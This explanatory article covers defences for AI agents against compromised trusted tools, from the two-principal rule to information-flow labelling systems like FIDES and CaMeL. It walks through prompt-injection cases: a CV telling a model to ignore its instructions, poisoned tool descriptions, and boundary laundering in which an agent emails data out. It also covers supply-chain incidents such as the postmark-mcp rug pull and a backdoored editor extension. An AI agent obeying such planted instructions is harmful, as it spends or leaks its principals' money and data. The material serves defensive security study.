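# Defences against a compromised trusted tool in AI agents: requiring two independent principals, and the limits of the requirement

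## Agents, trusted tools and the idea of requiring two principals

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf by calling tools. A tool is a program or service that either reads data (a search engine, a customer database) or causes an effect (sending an email, deleting a file, moving money). Security systems for agents often mark some tools as trusted, which means that the system accepts their output as a basis for consequential actions, or tool calls with an effect outside the conversation. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system still trusts its output. The attacker can then send the agent a false bank account number that looks like reliable company data.

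The two-principal rule is one defence against a compromised trusted tool. Before a consequential action takes effect, at least two independent parties must vouch for the value behind it or approve the action itself. The rule is decades older than language models, and its strengths and gaps are easier to see after understanding how an agent comes to act on a tool's output.

### How an agent calls a tool

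A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program called the host turns some of that text into action. The host gives the model a list of available tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The host carries out the call and appends the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model may then make another call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts every such request, whether it reads or writes, as a tool invocation that needs authorisation. Reads need it too because a fraudulent payment can begin with a harmless-looking lookup.

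Agents now usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). Its specification distinguishes hosts, the applications that open connections, from servers, which offer data and tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold increase within the year. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

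The protocol specifies the form of an exchange and leaves most questions of trust to whoever builds the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, a server can publish a schema for a tool's output, and the client (the connector inside the host) should check results against it. That check can confirm that an account number is a string of characters, but not whose account it is. The same page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not strictly require, that a human be able to deny a call.

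Most clients treat installation itself as the signal that a server deserves trust, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers (March 2026). So "trusted" may mean only that somebody once installed the tool, and the tool can change hands afterwards.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The user's request and the tools' results reach the model in one stretch of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in data the agent will read so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may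 well comply.

SQL injection, a problem that looks similar to prompt injection, allowed text typed into a web form to run as a database command. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely. Programmers can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because the engine processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

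Developers try to mark the parts of a model's input by putting outside text between delimiters or tagging each passage with a role such as "user" or "tool". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such markings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence routinely reach success rates close to 100% on models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can try repeatedly.

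David C advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code outside the model that constrains what the system can do. For consequential actions, this code is a gate, a program that checks each proposed call and allows or refuses it. The gate needs a criterion, and an obvious candidate is where the data came from.

### A payment to a supplier

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,000. The agent has to find the supplier's account number. A web tool fetches the supplier's public site, which lists a number. The company's internal supplier registry, also available as a tool, returns the number on file. A payment tool takes an amount and an account number and executes the transfer. The company has marked the registry as trusted and the web tool as untrusted, and a gate in front of the payment tool accepts only account numbers that come from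 a trusted tool.

An attacker who wants the €18,000 might start by altering the web page or building a convincing copy of it. The agent then has two conflicting numbers. Even if the model picks the wrong one, the gate rejects it because it came from the web, so checking the origin is enough to stop this attack.

A more careful attacker puts text into the registry instead of the website. If the registry stores whatever suppliers type into an online form, the attacker can submit a change of bank details, or write in the comments field that all payments should go to a different account until further notice. The registry's software then repeats the attacker's text while working exactly as its builders intended. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about an email inbox, which the agent has permission to read but which also delivers whatever strangers have put in their messages. A gate that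 checks only the tool's name will accept the attacker's account number. A finer system could label the comments field as outside text, which helps as long as someone has worked out which parts of a record outsiders can write.

The worst case is a compromised trusted tool, in which the attacker controls the registry's code, an administrator's account, the database, or the channel between the registry and the agent. The attacker can then falsify any field and doesn't need to inject an instruction. The registry returns a well-formed record with one wrong number, and the model does what the user asked, using the number the company told it to rely on. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions finds none, and the gate lets the payment through.

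A defence against hostile text repeated by a working tool may not protect against a compromised tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which labels agents and tools and blocks forbidden flows of information between them. SEAgent held the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's action goes through, to 0% against every attack type in the paper's benchmarks. But the paper's threat model assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, although an attacker may poison what they return. It therefore covers the false entry in the supplier form but not the registry whose code an attacker has rewritten.

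A formula from Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on agent security, helps to locate the difficulty. They score a claim on two scales: τ, the strength of the evidence for it, and π, the assurance about its source. With a threshold θ that the designer chooses,

Trust = High if τ ≥ θ and π is "attested" or "verified"; otherwise Low.

The false website fails on π. The compromised registry passes because it is the genuine service with its genuine credentials. The outcome then depends entirely on τ. If the company keeps account numbers only in the registry, it has no second source, outside the attacker's control, that could show the false number is wrong.

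### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. Staff had also given it permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

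The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He proposes using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a capability for the destination file, and an ordinary user has none for the billing file.

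The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to pay, and it reads text from people who lack that authority. If a line in the comments field redirects the transfer, a stranger has spent the company's money through the company's own agent. Surapani and colleagues likewise describe prompt injection as untrusted content that borrows the user's authority. David C is more pessimistic than Hardy was. Programmers could repair the compiler, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers have to limit the damage it can do. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, were the first to define formally what it means for a program to be free from such attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, the property that low-trust data does not influence high-trust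 results.

The compromised registry fits this picture badly. Supplying account numbers is the registry's job, and the agent is right to ask it for them. The attacker has taken over the party that held the authority, rather than borrowing authority from a confused program. The Trojan horse, a related problem that Hardy mentions, comes closer: a user gives a program authority by running it, and the program abuses that authority. Capabilities can keep the registry from reaching the payment tool and other systems it doesn't need, but they can't stop it from supplying a false account number. As long as one source is enough to release a payment, whoever controls that source can direct the payment.

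### Two keys

The two-principal rule requires at least two independent principals to endorse a value or approve an action before it takes effect. A principal is a person, service or organisation that holds its own credentials and can vouch for or approve something. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. Principals are independent if compromising one gives an attacker no help in compromising another.

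For the supplier, the gate might require two endorsements of the account number, one from the registry and one from a member of the finance staff who has phoned the supplier on a number she already had. An attacker who controls the registry can produce the first endorsement, but getting the second requires a separate attack on a person, by other means. Asking the registry twice adds nothing, and neither does asking a second agent that looks the number up in the same registry. A match between the registry and the website adds little, because the attacker can put up a website too.

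Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle separation of privilege, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it was relevant to computers. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organisations or individuals can each hold one, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the protected information. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. The benefit comes from keeping the keys separate, because two keys kept together are in practice no safer than one.

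In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson borrowed a related practice from accounting, called separation of duty. In one of their examples, a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and another authorises the payment. A clerk who could do all of this alone could invent an order and send the payment to a friend. When a different person does each step, the fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson were concerned with the integrity of data, meaning whether the records in the computer match the world outside, and the supplier's account number raises the same concern.

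NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still includes the rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, under the names "dual authorization" and "two-person control". Two authorised individuals must approve a command before it executes. NIST presents the control as a protection against insiders, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response. This guidance concerns human approvers. Two software services may share an administrator, a cloud account or a library, and an attacker who compromises the shared part controls both services, which rotation does not prevent.

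If the attacker controls at most one principal, and the gate passes an account number only when two different principals have endorsed it, then at least one endorsement of any number that passes came from a principal outside the attacker's control. A single compromise is therefore not enough by itself to get a number through the gate, however complete it is and however well the attacker knows the system.

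The argument goes no further, because a principal the attacker doesn't control can still be wrong. Suppose the attacker compromises no system but sends a forged letter on the supplier's letterhead, with new bank details and a new telephone number. A clerk enters both in the registry. The colleague who has to confirm the change no longer has the supplier's old number, so she calls the new one, and the person who answers reads the account number back to her. Both endorsements are genuine, so the gate opens as designed and the €18,000 goes to the attacker.

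## How a trusted tool comes to deliver an attacker's data

The supplier example assumed that an attacker had already taken over the registry. Attackers can do this in several ways, many of which require no access to the systems of the company that runs the agent. These methods work because a host usually bases its trust on something that stays the same when the tool changes, such as a name in a configuration file, a publisher's account or a web address.

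### A malicious update after a clean history

Suppose a company installs an MCP server so that its agent can send email. The staff try it for a few weeks, find that it works and mark it as trusted. That label also covers whatever the server's author publishes next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *When MCP Servers Attack* how the next version can arrive unnoticed. Most hosts start every configured server without asking again, and a server's setup instructions can contain a flag that makes the host fetch the latest version at each launch. An author can therefore publish a useful tool, wait until people depend on it and then replace it with a malicious one, which is called a rug pull.

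After a rug pull, the attacker controls all of the tool's code and therefore everything it returns. The agent sees the same tool name, description and result format as before. A system that labels data by source tool will still mark the new version's output as trusted.

This happened to users of postmark-mcp in September 2025. According to the security company Koi, a software engineer in Paris copied the code of the official MCP server for Postmark, a commercial email-sending service, from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet put its own server on npm. Anyone who searched npm for the official server would have found only the copy.

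The first fifteen versions of the package worked as advertised, and developers recommended it to one another. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added a single line that copied every outgoing message to the package's developer through the BCC field, which other recipients can't see. These messages included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

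The agent had no way to notice the leak. The model asked the tool to send a message to a customer, and the server sent it and correctly reported success. The server added the extra address only after receiving the request, so a check beforehand would have found only the correct recipient, and requiring approval for the message would not have stopped the leak. This developer apparently wanted copies of other people's mail, but anyone who can insert that line of code can also insert one that changes what the tool returns to the agent.

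Koi's software flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers asked the developer for an explanation. He didn't reply, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed still forwarded mail.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations sending a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports a little over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes the 300 organisations as 20% of 15,000 users, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, so 15,000 is probably a slip for 1,500. The true number of organisations may be well below 300, because one organisation can download a package many times and some downloads were of the clean versions.

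### A hijacked publisher or marketplace listing

An attacker can take over another publisher's reputation instead of spending months building one. A registry generally accepts a new version from anyone who holds the publisher's access token, a secret string that works like a password. Barbero (2025), in *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, reported that developers had accidentally left tokens for Open VSX, a registry of extensions (add-on programs) for code editors, in public code repositories. Anyone who found a working token could have published or modified an extension in the developer's name.

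A trusted tool may recommend an extension whose name anyone can still register. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes AI code editors that recommended extensions under names nobody had registered on Open VSX. Koi registered the names with harmless placeholders to keep attackers out. One placeholder had no icon and a description identifying it as a placeholder, but it was still installed more than 500 times.

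On 29 October 2026 an attacker got a malicious program into a genuine, well-known listing, that of Anthropic's extension for Claude Code, a coding agent. The listing was in the extension marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, states that a modified version of the extension, which Anthropic had not made, was available there from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. By Cursor's count, at most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor first named version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312, as Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reported.

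Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, took the file apart. Hall runs Phorion, the security firm that found the backdoor. The attacker had put a block of code in front of the normal extension and left the rest looking as it should. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, so the user didn't have to click anything. It then did several things in order:

- It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login.
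- It tried to switch on the machine's SSH service.
- It opened an outgoing connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back, and installed a script to retry about once a minute, even after a restart.
- It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the username, working directory and public internet address.

The report to the attacker also contained the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The names alone would show the attacker which machines were worth returning to.

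Programming mistakes limited the damage. On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off, got an error because it lacked administrator rights, and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. On Windows, it passed a command to a program that a standard Windows installation doesn't have. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to most machines. Hall was more cautious, because a Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login was open to the attacker. The extension also planted the key and sent out the machine's details even where the attacker could not log in.

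Cursor removed the file, closed the whole marketplace, checked that nobody had tampered with other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. Cursor did not explain in its notice how the attacker got in. According to early reports, the malicious file was also on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this. Mynavi News adds that Microsoft, which analysed the code, found no sign of malicious copies on its own marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems had not been breached. The evidence points to Cursor's marketplace rather than to Anthropic.

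Sharma told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real. A rule allowing extensions from Anthropic would have allowed this one. The agent wouldn't have noticed anything odd either, although the attacker's code was running alongside it with the user's permissions. The code Hall describes was meant to gain remote access and didn't alter the agent's inputs. But with the same permissions, it could have rewritten project files that the agent reads, and the agent would have treated them as the developer's own work.

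In 2026, the group TeamPCP attacked other developer tools, according to research by the security firm Wiz that the software consultancy Thoughtworks cites. The targets included the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from AI coding tools to language models. In each case, somebody exploited stolen credentials within hours.

### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

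A tool's author writes the description that the model reads before it calls any tool, and many users never look at it. In a tool poisoning attack, the author hides instructions in this description. The attack can succeed even if the tool itself does nothing harmful.

According to Zhao and colleagues, such text can persuade the model to choose the attacker's tool over a better one. It can also request more information than the tool needs, redirect the model's next steps, or imitate another tool. They give a similar example with server names, in which a malicious "official-paypal-server" sits next to PayPal's real "paypal-mcp-server". The model may infer from the word "official" that it should use the malicious server.

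Suppose the payment agent in the supplier example also has a currency converter, and an attacker has added a note to its description. The note says that supplier records are often out of date and that the model should save a certain account number to the registry before making a payment. If the agent is allowed to write to the registry and the model complies, the agent saves the false number under the company's own authority, and the registry later returns it with a trusted label. The attacker needs no access to the registry or the payment tool. A system that labels only what tools return would not label the converter's description.

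Researchers have been measuring this weakness since at least 2025, when the MCPTox benchmark tested models against poisoned descriptions of tools from real MCP servers and found that many complied. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* reports that in the tests by Zhao and colleagues the same year, misleading descriptions often worked, while attacks through configuration, start-up code and tool behaviour succeeded every time. The models in both studies are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

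A more recent study by OX Security, a software security company, measured how often attackers use the technique. Infosecurity Magazine reports that between July and October 2026 the company analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI (the equivalent registry for Python), MCP servers and agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Among the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded, the traditional method of malicious packages. Among flagged skills, the shares were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

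These are shares of what OX flagged, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers are poisoned. They suggest that a scanner built to detect malicious code will miss much of the problem, because a skill with no code can still misdirect an agent.

### A remote server whose code changes unseen

A local MCP server is a package on the user's machine, so the user can pin its version, compare its files with the published ones, and read the changes before accepting an update. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the user has only its address. The operator, or an attacker who has broken into the operator's systems, can replace the code at any time without releasing a new version.

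*Exposed by Design*, a 2026 security assessment of MCP servers on the open internet, <br>

points out that a running server may differ substantially from its entry in a registry. *Exposed by Design* also cites a scan of 7,973 such servers, most of which lacked credentials under OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may connect. In OX's study, 67% of servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so outsiders could not check which code was in use. Infosecurity Magazine's article leaves unclear whether that is a share of the flagged servers or of all the servers examined. OX could identify an owner of the source code for only 70% of MCP servers, against 93% of npm packages.

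An attacker may be able to buy the address of a trusted server. OX also examined more than 15,000 listed MCP servers, and Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that over 2% of the server hostnames no longer led anywhere. Some of those names were for sale, and whoever buys one receives the calls of every agent still configured to use it, without having to break into anything. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) adds that other listed servers were reachable only through consumer tunnelling services, which people commonly use to expose a program on a personal computer to the internet.

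The agent sees the same address as before and gets replies in the expected form. If the trusted label is attached to the address, the new operator's replies are trusted too. A host could store a copy of each tool's description and raise an alarm when the text changes. This would catch a newly poisoned description, but not a server that keeps its description and starts returning different account numbers. Such a server could even return correct data to a security scanner and false data only to one company's agent.

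### A compromised upstream source

A tool can also deliver false data when its own code, publisher and address are all legitimate. Most tools fetch their answers from somewhere else, such as a database, a file store or another company's service. An attacker who can write to that source controls what the tool returns. Steve Croce of the software company Anaconda told Help Net Security that the resource behind an MCP server is the next big route of attack after the model and the host.

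An attacker might steal a database administrator's password and change one row in the supplier registry. The registry software then correctly returns the altered row. It looks like an ordinary supplier record to the agent, and it gets the trusted label because it came from the registry. Marking the comments field as outside text would not help, because the administrator's password lets the attacker change any field.

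In a June 2026 experiment, a group called AIR exposed a related weakness by publishing a fake agent skill that linked to an outside page. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the skill passed because the scanners checked only the package AIR submitted, and AIR could rewrite the linked page after the scan. AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents is doubtful, and The Next Web treats it as such, but others have independently demonstrated the gap in the scanners.

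### Why inspection before installation cannot settle the matter

An obvious response is to examine tools more carefully before trusting them, and there is plenty of room for improvement. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers submitted a malicious server to three popular listing sites, one of which, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". According to OX Security's *Breaking News*, nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's registry blocked it.

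Automatic scanners have done poorly too. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack, and ran two open-source scanners on them. One scanner found only four. The other caught most of the servers with openly malicious code or configuration, but missed deceptive descriptions and subtle manipulation in prompts and outputs. Scanners may have improved since. Zhao suggests checking whether a tool's code does what its description promises, which would help detect some of the servers the second scanner missed.

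Better inspection would stop many attacks. In OX's study, 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version OX observed, so a good inspector could have rejected them at the start. The share that were malicious from their first release may be lower, since OX began watching in July 2026 and some servers could have turned malicious before then. Koi's software caught postmark-mcp because its behaviour changed, but that method can't catch a tool that was malicious from the beginning, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

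Even a perfect inspection covers only the version inspected. Someone who read every line of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have been right to approve it, but version 1.0.16 would still have copied their mail. Inspecting every update can prevent this for local packages if the reviewers are quick and careful enough. Waiting before installing also helps in some cases. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious Claude Code extension, which was gone after eleven hours, but not postmark-mcp 1.0.16, which was available for about a week before Koi's report. With a remote server, users can't be sure that the server is running the code they inspected.

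Code inspection can't detect the problem in the supplier registry. A reviewer who reads all the code will correctly conclude that the software is sound, but can't learn from it which account number the database will contain when the agent pays the invoice.

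## How trust labels are assigned and passed on, and how they become false

The gate in the supplier example checks whether an account number came from a trusted tool. This check is easy when the agent copies the number straight from a tool's result into the payment call. But agents also summarise what they read, save notes for later and feed one tool's output into another. Each of these steps produces new data, which needs its own label. If the labelling rules are loose, an attacker's number can reach the gate with a trusted label even though nobody has broken into the registry.

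### Ordering data by trust

An integrity label records how much the system trusts the source of a piece of data. Many designs have only two labels, trusted and untrusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds a third between them for notes the agent writes itself.

Kenneth Biba developed several policies of this kind for computer systems in the 1970s, and lecture slides from Purdue University compare them. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the level of that data, and so does anything it modifies afterwards. The new level is min(i(s), i(o)), where i(s) is the program's level and i(o) is the data's. Under his ring policy, levels stay fixed, and a program may read anything and still write at its own level, on the assumption that it processes its inputs correctly. The low-water-mark policy requires less trust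 in programs, but it still depends on the assumption that they pick up bad information only from what they read, so neither policy covers a program that introduces false data itself.

Security systems for agents usually express the low-water-mark idea in the notation of lattices, which Dorothy Denning applied to information flow in 1976. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write it as

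ℓz = ℓx ⊔ ℓy

Here z is data derived from x and y, ℓ is a label, and ⊔, the "join", gives the lowest label that is at least as high as the labels of both inputs. If T means trusted and U untrusted, then T ⊔ U = U. This order puts untrusted at the top, the reverse of Biba's scale, because data may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back. In either order, a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input.

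*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes more detailed labels, which list everyone who could have written a piece of data. If Alice and Bob could edit one document and Bob and Carol another, a text that combines both documents gets the label {Alice, Bob, Carol}.

Labels only have an effect when a gate checks them. Costa and colleagues' basic policy permits a consequential action only if

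ℓf ⊔ ℓ1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓn = T

where ℓf is the label of the text that led the model to choose this call, and ℓ1 to ℓn are the labels of the call's arguments. One untrusted argument is enough to block the action. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to conditions. If a plan says to pay at once when an email calls the invoice urgent, the payment inherits the email's label, even though the amount and the account number came from elsewhere.

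Noninterference is the strongest guarantee that labels can provide. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it means that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. For example, an attacker could not change any trusted value by rewriting the supplier's website. The guarantee does not cover data that is labelled trusted from the start.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, applies these rules to an agent. Because it can't determine which part of a model's input influenced the answer, it gives the answer the join of the labels of everything the model has read. In a simple agent, once the model has read one web page, the whole conversation is untrusted and the gate blocks every payment.

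FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted results. It stores them in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second, "quarantined" model without tools to extract something from it. The system can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so that an attacker controls at most one bit, a risk that a policy may allow.

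In the supplier example, the number from the website goes into a hidden variable labelled untrusted, while the registry's number stays visible and trusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. A basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on. But with GPT-4o, now an old model, FIDES with checks completed only 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the basic agent. Using a stronger reasoning model reduced this gap.

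The zero depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's own attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. This tests the gate fairly, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its own data correctly.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than noninterference, because it covers direct flows of data but not information that leaks through the agent's choice of which tools to call. Costa and colleagues thought ruling out those indirect flows would block too much useful work.

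FIDES was not designed to deal with a compromised tool. Kolluri and colleagues state that both FIDES and CaMeL, a similar system, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' implementations are trusted, and that only the data sources may be hostile. Costa and colleagues also trust tool descriptions, so FIDES does not protect against a poisoned description either. Their example of a tool that returns trusted information is a search of a corporate database, much like the supplier registry.

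FIDES now ships as an experimental Python feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, a tool result without a label counts as untrusted by default, so the output of a tool that a developer forgot to label can't pass a check that requires trusted data. But a developer can declare that everything a tool returns is trusted, and this overrides the rule that combines the labels of the tool's inputs. The override is close to Biba's ring policy. The documentation recommends it for tools that fetch data, not for tools that transform it. It is safe only if developers sort their tools correctly.

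Labels can also come from the tool's own server. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version of GitHub's MCP server that labels its results, marking files from private repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. The server has more information about its data than the agent does, so its labels can be more precise. But an attacker who controls a server can make it label anything as trusted. The post's guarantees depend on labels that attackers can't manipulate, and a compromised server violates that condition.

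### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, without tools, extracts information from whatever the plan fetches. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before each call.

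For the invoice, the plan might look up the supplier in the registry, take the account number from the record, and pay €18,000 to that account. The planning model doesn't see the record, so text in the record's comments field can't add a step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't create a new one.

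Text in the comments field can still change a value, because it might cause the extracting model to return the attacker's number instead of the one in the proper field. Only the policy on the payment tool can then prevent the theft. If that policy accepts any number whose source is the registry, the payment goes through.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. They built a coordinating agent with two assistants, one for a database and one for notifications, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated that instruction as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the notification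 agent. The notification agent's planning model treats requests as trusted instructions, so the agent sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The researchers then ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. It fell to 0.0% when the agents passed data through a separate channel hidden from the receiving agent's planner. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off all policies on values, so these figures cover hijacked plans but not false account numbers.

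### Who decides which tools are trusted

All these systems need someone to decide what to trust at the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that CaMeL expects users to know which tools they can trust, and calls this a strong assumption. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) has developers and administrators label whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. This is less work, but the labels are coarser, and the system still assumes that the tools behave correctly. *APPA* (2026) allows an "unknown" label for tools that nobody has assessed, which avoids guessing. But it still counts the declared descriptions of tool behaviour as part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold.

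### Three ways to launder a label

Even if people assign every initial label correctly, untrusted data can acquire a trusted label later. Louck studies this in agents with long-term memory, which may act on an attacker's text weeks after reading it. Louck calls a defence "malleable" if an attacker can transform an item so that the defence ranks it higher without real approval from a trusted party. Louck identifies three such transformations.

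A trust label can become false when an agent summarises what it has read. Suppose the agent visits an attacker's copy of a supplier's website and saves a note, in its own words, that includes the account number given there. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent finds the note. The note looks like an ordinary record of the agent's work, and it may no longer show that the account number came from the website.

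A trusted tool can also repeat untrusted text, which Louck calls a tool echo. The agent might pass the number from the fake website to an internal service that checks the format of account numbers. The service returns the same number, neatly spaced. A gate that checks only which tool returned the number last treats it as coming from a trusted internal service.

Finally, an attacker can fake agreement by putting the same number on a website, in an emailed PDF and in a forum post. A defence that counts matching sources finds three, although one person wrote them all.

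The problem also occurs outside memory. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) cites Romanchuk and Bondar's work on "semantic laundering", in which a poorly supported claim becomes acceptable because it has passed through a trusted agent interface.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item when it enters memory, based on the channel it arrived through, regardless of its content. An agent's note about a fake website therefore stays untrusted however it is worded. Untrusted items never count as support for one another, so planting three copies is no more effective than planting one. An untrusted value can be used only if independent trusted parties support it or the user approves the specific action.

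To test the reasoning, Louck built a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. When the gate relied on an item's content or on a link derived from it, the program found a successful attack in three steps: save an untrusted item, paraphrase it, and act on it. Attacks also succeeded when Louck removed the labels that items receive on entry. These results apply to the small model, but Louck also argues, partly by hand, that the full design is safe for memories of any size.

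### The boundary rule

To stop tool echoes, the system must determine whether a tool's output depends on untrusted input. It usually can't inspect the tool's internals, so Louck applies a rule at the boundary of the call. The output counts as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and every argument and memory item used in the call is trusted. Otherwise, the rule taints the output (marks it as untrusted).

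Under the rule, a number from the web stays untrusted after passing through the format checker, so the gate blocks the payment. If the user instead names the supplier and the agent looks that name up in the registry, the payment goes ahead because the input is trusted and the registry is on the list.

Invoices usually arrive by email, though. If the agent looks up the supplier's name from an emailed invoice in the registry, one input is untrusted, so the rule marks the account number as untrusted even when it is correct. This caution is partly justified, because whoever wrote the invoice chose which record the agent would look up and could have named a different supplier. But most invoices are genuine, and a person would have to confirm each of these payments.

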